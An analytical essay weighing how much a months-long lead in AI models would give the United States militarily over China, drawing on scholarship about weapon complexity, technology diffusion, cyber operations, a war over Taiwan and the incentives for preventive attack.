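Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli give a reason to think a military lead could last much longer than a lead in AI models. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), they argue that weapons have become so complex that a rival can no longer copy them easily, even with stolen plans. The American F-4 fighter of 1958 had about a thousand lines of software, while the F-22 had 1.7 million. Every added component can interfere with the others, and engineers learn to prevent this through years of testing. A spy cannot steal much of that knowledge because it is spread across whole organisations.

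"Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet" compares two attempts at imitation. Britain commissioned HMS Dreadnought, a battleship that made earlier ones obsolete, in December 1906, and Germany had a comparable ship in service less than three years later. The American F-22 stealth fighter entered service in December 2005. China had access to much stolen information and to parts from suppliers around the world, but its own stealth fighter, the J-20, entered service only in 2017, with engines that fell short of what its designers wanted.

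A lead of months in AI does not necessarily become a lead of 12 years in weapons. The F-22 came out of decades of American experience with aircraft, engines and stealth. A laboratory that is three months ahead gives its country's engineers a better assistant for three months before the rival's engineers have one too. AI may even weaken the barrier that Gilli and Gilli describe, if it can supply some of the experience that a follower's engineers lack.

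A rival can also counter a weapon without copying it. China has built missiles that threaten the airfields and ships that American aircraft depend on, and Fearon already considers this a big problem for the United States. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, draws the same lesson from Ukraine, where every advance in drones has led to new defences, from jamming to simple netting. Both sides lose equipment so quickly that supply limits what a clever system can do. He expects AGI to increase the advantage of advanced forces over backward ones, but to add less against an advanced opponent that lacks AGI.

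In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, explains why AI should spread quickly. He compares it to electricity or the combustion engine, because it improves many weapons but is not itself a weapon. When companies develop such a technology for ordinary customers, they have strong reasons to sell it widely, and other countries' armed forces soon get it too, so the first user's advantage is short. The advantage would last longer for military uses that have no commercial equivalent, or that need more computing than a rival can afford.

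Later events support him on how quickly AI spreads. In June 2024, researchers with links to the Chinese army described a military intelligence tool they had built on Meta's Llama. Nobody outside the Chinese army knows whether any unit used it.

However, Horowitz argues in an earlier book, *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), that states find an innovation hard to adopt when it is expensive, and harder still when they have to reorganise their armed forces around it. Britain pioneered the aircraft carrier, but the United States and Japan were the first to organise their fleets around it and make it a decisive weapon.

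Together these studies suggest that China will soon have comparable models but will take longer to build comparable weapons, and that the lag between laboratories has little effect on when it will have those weapons. A lead in models is most valuable for capabilities that depend almost entirely on software.

### Intelligence and cyber operations

An intelligence agency can use a better model almost at once. Winter-Levy noted that the United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can review, so a model that analyzes them well would help even without new satellites. China might also never learn that American analysts had started finding things they used to miss, whereas it could see an American fleet grow.

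Three months of this could be worth a great deal, because information often stays useful after the advantage that produced it is gone. Knowing how a rival's air defences communicate might help for years. The leader can also use the new model to find secrets in material it collected long ago.

Hacking has similar attractions. In the SolarWinds operation, Russian intelligence officers hid malicious code in an update to widely used American software. They had access from about March to December 2020, roughly as long as the highest current estimates of how far China lags in AI. About 18,000 customers installed the update, and the hackers then broke into about 100 companies and nine federal agencies. The operation probably gave Moscow a lot of information, but the United States made no political concession because of it.

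Cyberattacks have a poor record as a means of pressure. The Stuxnet worm, which the United States and Israel reportedly developed, destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. Weisiger adds that Russia had every reason to use all its cyber weapons in Ukraine, yet never disabled Ukrainian society. He thinks AI could make attacks more effective, but sees no reliable way for it to reach systems that aren't connected to an outside network.

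If China's best models reach the American level of hacking ability after four to seven months, Chinese defenders could also use them to find and remove much of the hidden access the leader had gained to their networks. Defenders in the leading country also benefit from those months, as the effort to fix browsers with early access to Mythos Preview showed.

Fearon thinks widespread hacking might make war slightly less likely, because a general who can't be sure his systems are clean will hesitate to start a complicated operation. That holds if both sides are about equally capable. He allows that a state that could remove every intruder from its networks and disable its enemy's communications would have a great advantage, at least for a short time.

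### A regional war

A short advantage could matter a great deal in a war over a limited piece of territory. Fearon says nuclear weapons protect a state's core much better than territory at the margin. Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it retake much of Nagorno-Karabakh from Armenian forces in 2020. The war lasted 44 days, far too short a time for the losing side to rebuild its forces around the same technology, and Azerbaijan kept the land.

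Armenia had no nuclear weapons, but the same point about timing applies to nuclear powers. A state that wants to take something needs an advantage only while the operation lasts, whereas a state that wants to keep things as they are has to be strong enough all the time. If the United States used a six-month lead to make Taiwan safer, China could wait six months. If China used a six-month advantage in targeting to capture Taiwan, the United States would not undo the capture by catching up.

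A lead of months is thus worth more to the side that wants to change who controls territory. Fearon gives the example of China using better targeting to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. China is behind in frontier models, but it might put its models to military use sooner than the United States does. The United States would then face the danger of a short Chinese lead in weapons while still leading in models.

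Other facts about such a war favour the defender. Attacking forces have to cross open ground or water, and better sensors make them easier to find and hit. Weisiger argues that no attacker, however intelligent, can reason its way around a well-prepared defence. Germany's surprise attack through the Ardennes in 1940 defeated France, but it could have ended in disaster if the French and British had seen the plan sooner. An AI system might identify the plan with the best odds, but that plan could still fail.

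A regional war also carries nuclear risk. That risk restrains a side less the more it cares about the outcome, and Beijing may care more about Taiwan than Washington does. In a war over Taiwan, willingness to run nuclear risks could therefore matter more than either side's models, though a lead in AI might still decide a war over a small island that neither side would risk much for.

### Acting before the lead closes

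A temporary lead can be dangerous even if it is worth little. The leader may want to use its advantage while it lasts, and the follower may want to stop the leader before the advantage grows. A simple inequality describes the temptation. Acting now looks worthwhile if

Δp × V > C

where V is the value of what is at stake, Δp is how much acting now raises the chance of getting it, compared with waiting, and C is the expected cost of acting.

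An open attack between two states that can destroy each other has an enormous expected cost, C. It is much lower for sabotage and hacking, particularly if the victim can't prove who was responsible. An operation that raised the chance of success by only five percentage points would look worthwhile if C were below 5% of the stake. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, lists possible targets, including chip factories, power lines, the models and the researchers who build them.

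The longer a follower expects the lead to last, the more tempted it is to attack. A government that expects to have equally good models in six months has little to gain from attacking a rival's data centre. Mueller suggests that China might be content to get to AGI second, steal what it can, and then try to use the technology better than the United States does. A preventive attack would spoil that plan. If China believed that the American lead would become permanent, V and Δp would both be much larger.

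This is a problem for anyone trying to make a short lead last, because a more convincing plan gives China more reason to disrupt it. A commentary in AI Frontiers by Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation illustrates how the follower might reason. Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI could make satellites and missile interceptors cheap enough for the leader to threaten its rival's nuclear forces. He adds that a lagging state could interfere successfully only before the leader had trained sufficiently capable models. His forecast conflicts with the assumption that both sides can still retaliate, but Chinese officials would only need to find it plausible to have a reason to interfere early.

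*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* considers the same danger in an imagined Cold War where the United States acquired intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, while the Soviet Union still relied on bombers. Both sides would have been tempted to strike first. In reality, weapons improved slowly enough for each side to protect its forces in time. According to the essay, automated military research might make weapons improve too quickly for that.

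Past preventive attacks give some reassurance. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, but none of these countries had nuclear weapons. A Council on Foreign Relations essay on proliferation describes the moment when a country is about to cross the nuclear threshold as the most dangerous part of the process. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites in 1963 and 1964 but decided against it, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

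Some writers think AI is different because the prize is greater. A Lowy Institute commentary argues that the first-mover advantage of AGI turns a stalemate into a race, in which each side has a reason to launch an unsafe system before the other does. This argument doesn't hold if the rival can still retaliate and will have a similar system within months, but leaders who believe it could still start a race. RAND's exercises with an AGI scenario suggest that such beliefs affect policy recommendations. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who expected a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the US government's usual procedures.

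In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recommends mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. The leader would give up little by accepting restraint if its advantage were as limited as Fearon and Weisiger think.

### Evidence that could settle the question

Better data on military adoption would help most. Researchers could record when each new model became available, when American and Chinese military units began using it for real work, and how many did so. If China's armed forces regularly adopted comparable models sooner than America's did, the lead between laboratories would be a poor guide to military power. A lag of months between models would understate the American advantage if American units were consistently a year or more ahead in adoption.

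War games would provide a second kind of evidence. An institute could run the same crisis over Taiwan many times and randomly give one side an AI lead of zero, three, six or twelve months. Half the teams would be told that the lead was temporary, and the rest that it might become permanent. If six months rarely changed who won or what either side conceded, the argument from deterrence would look stronger. If it often decided the fighting without nuclear escalation, Fearon's marginal territory would deserve much more attention. Comparing the two groups would show how much believing that a lead might last makes people attack early. War games can't reproduce the fear of a real nuclear crisis, so their results would be more convincing about how the fighting would go than about how leaders would behave.

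Historians could improve the record of coercion by listing the demands that states made, publicly or privately, while they held a temporary technological advantage over a nuclear-armed rival. The list should also include concessions they won before anyone issued a threat. Many of the relevant files are still secret, and those on AI will probably stay closed for decades, long after the present lead has ended.
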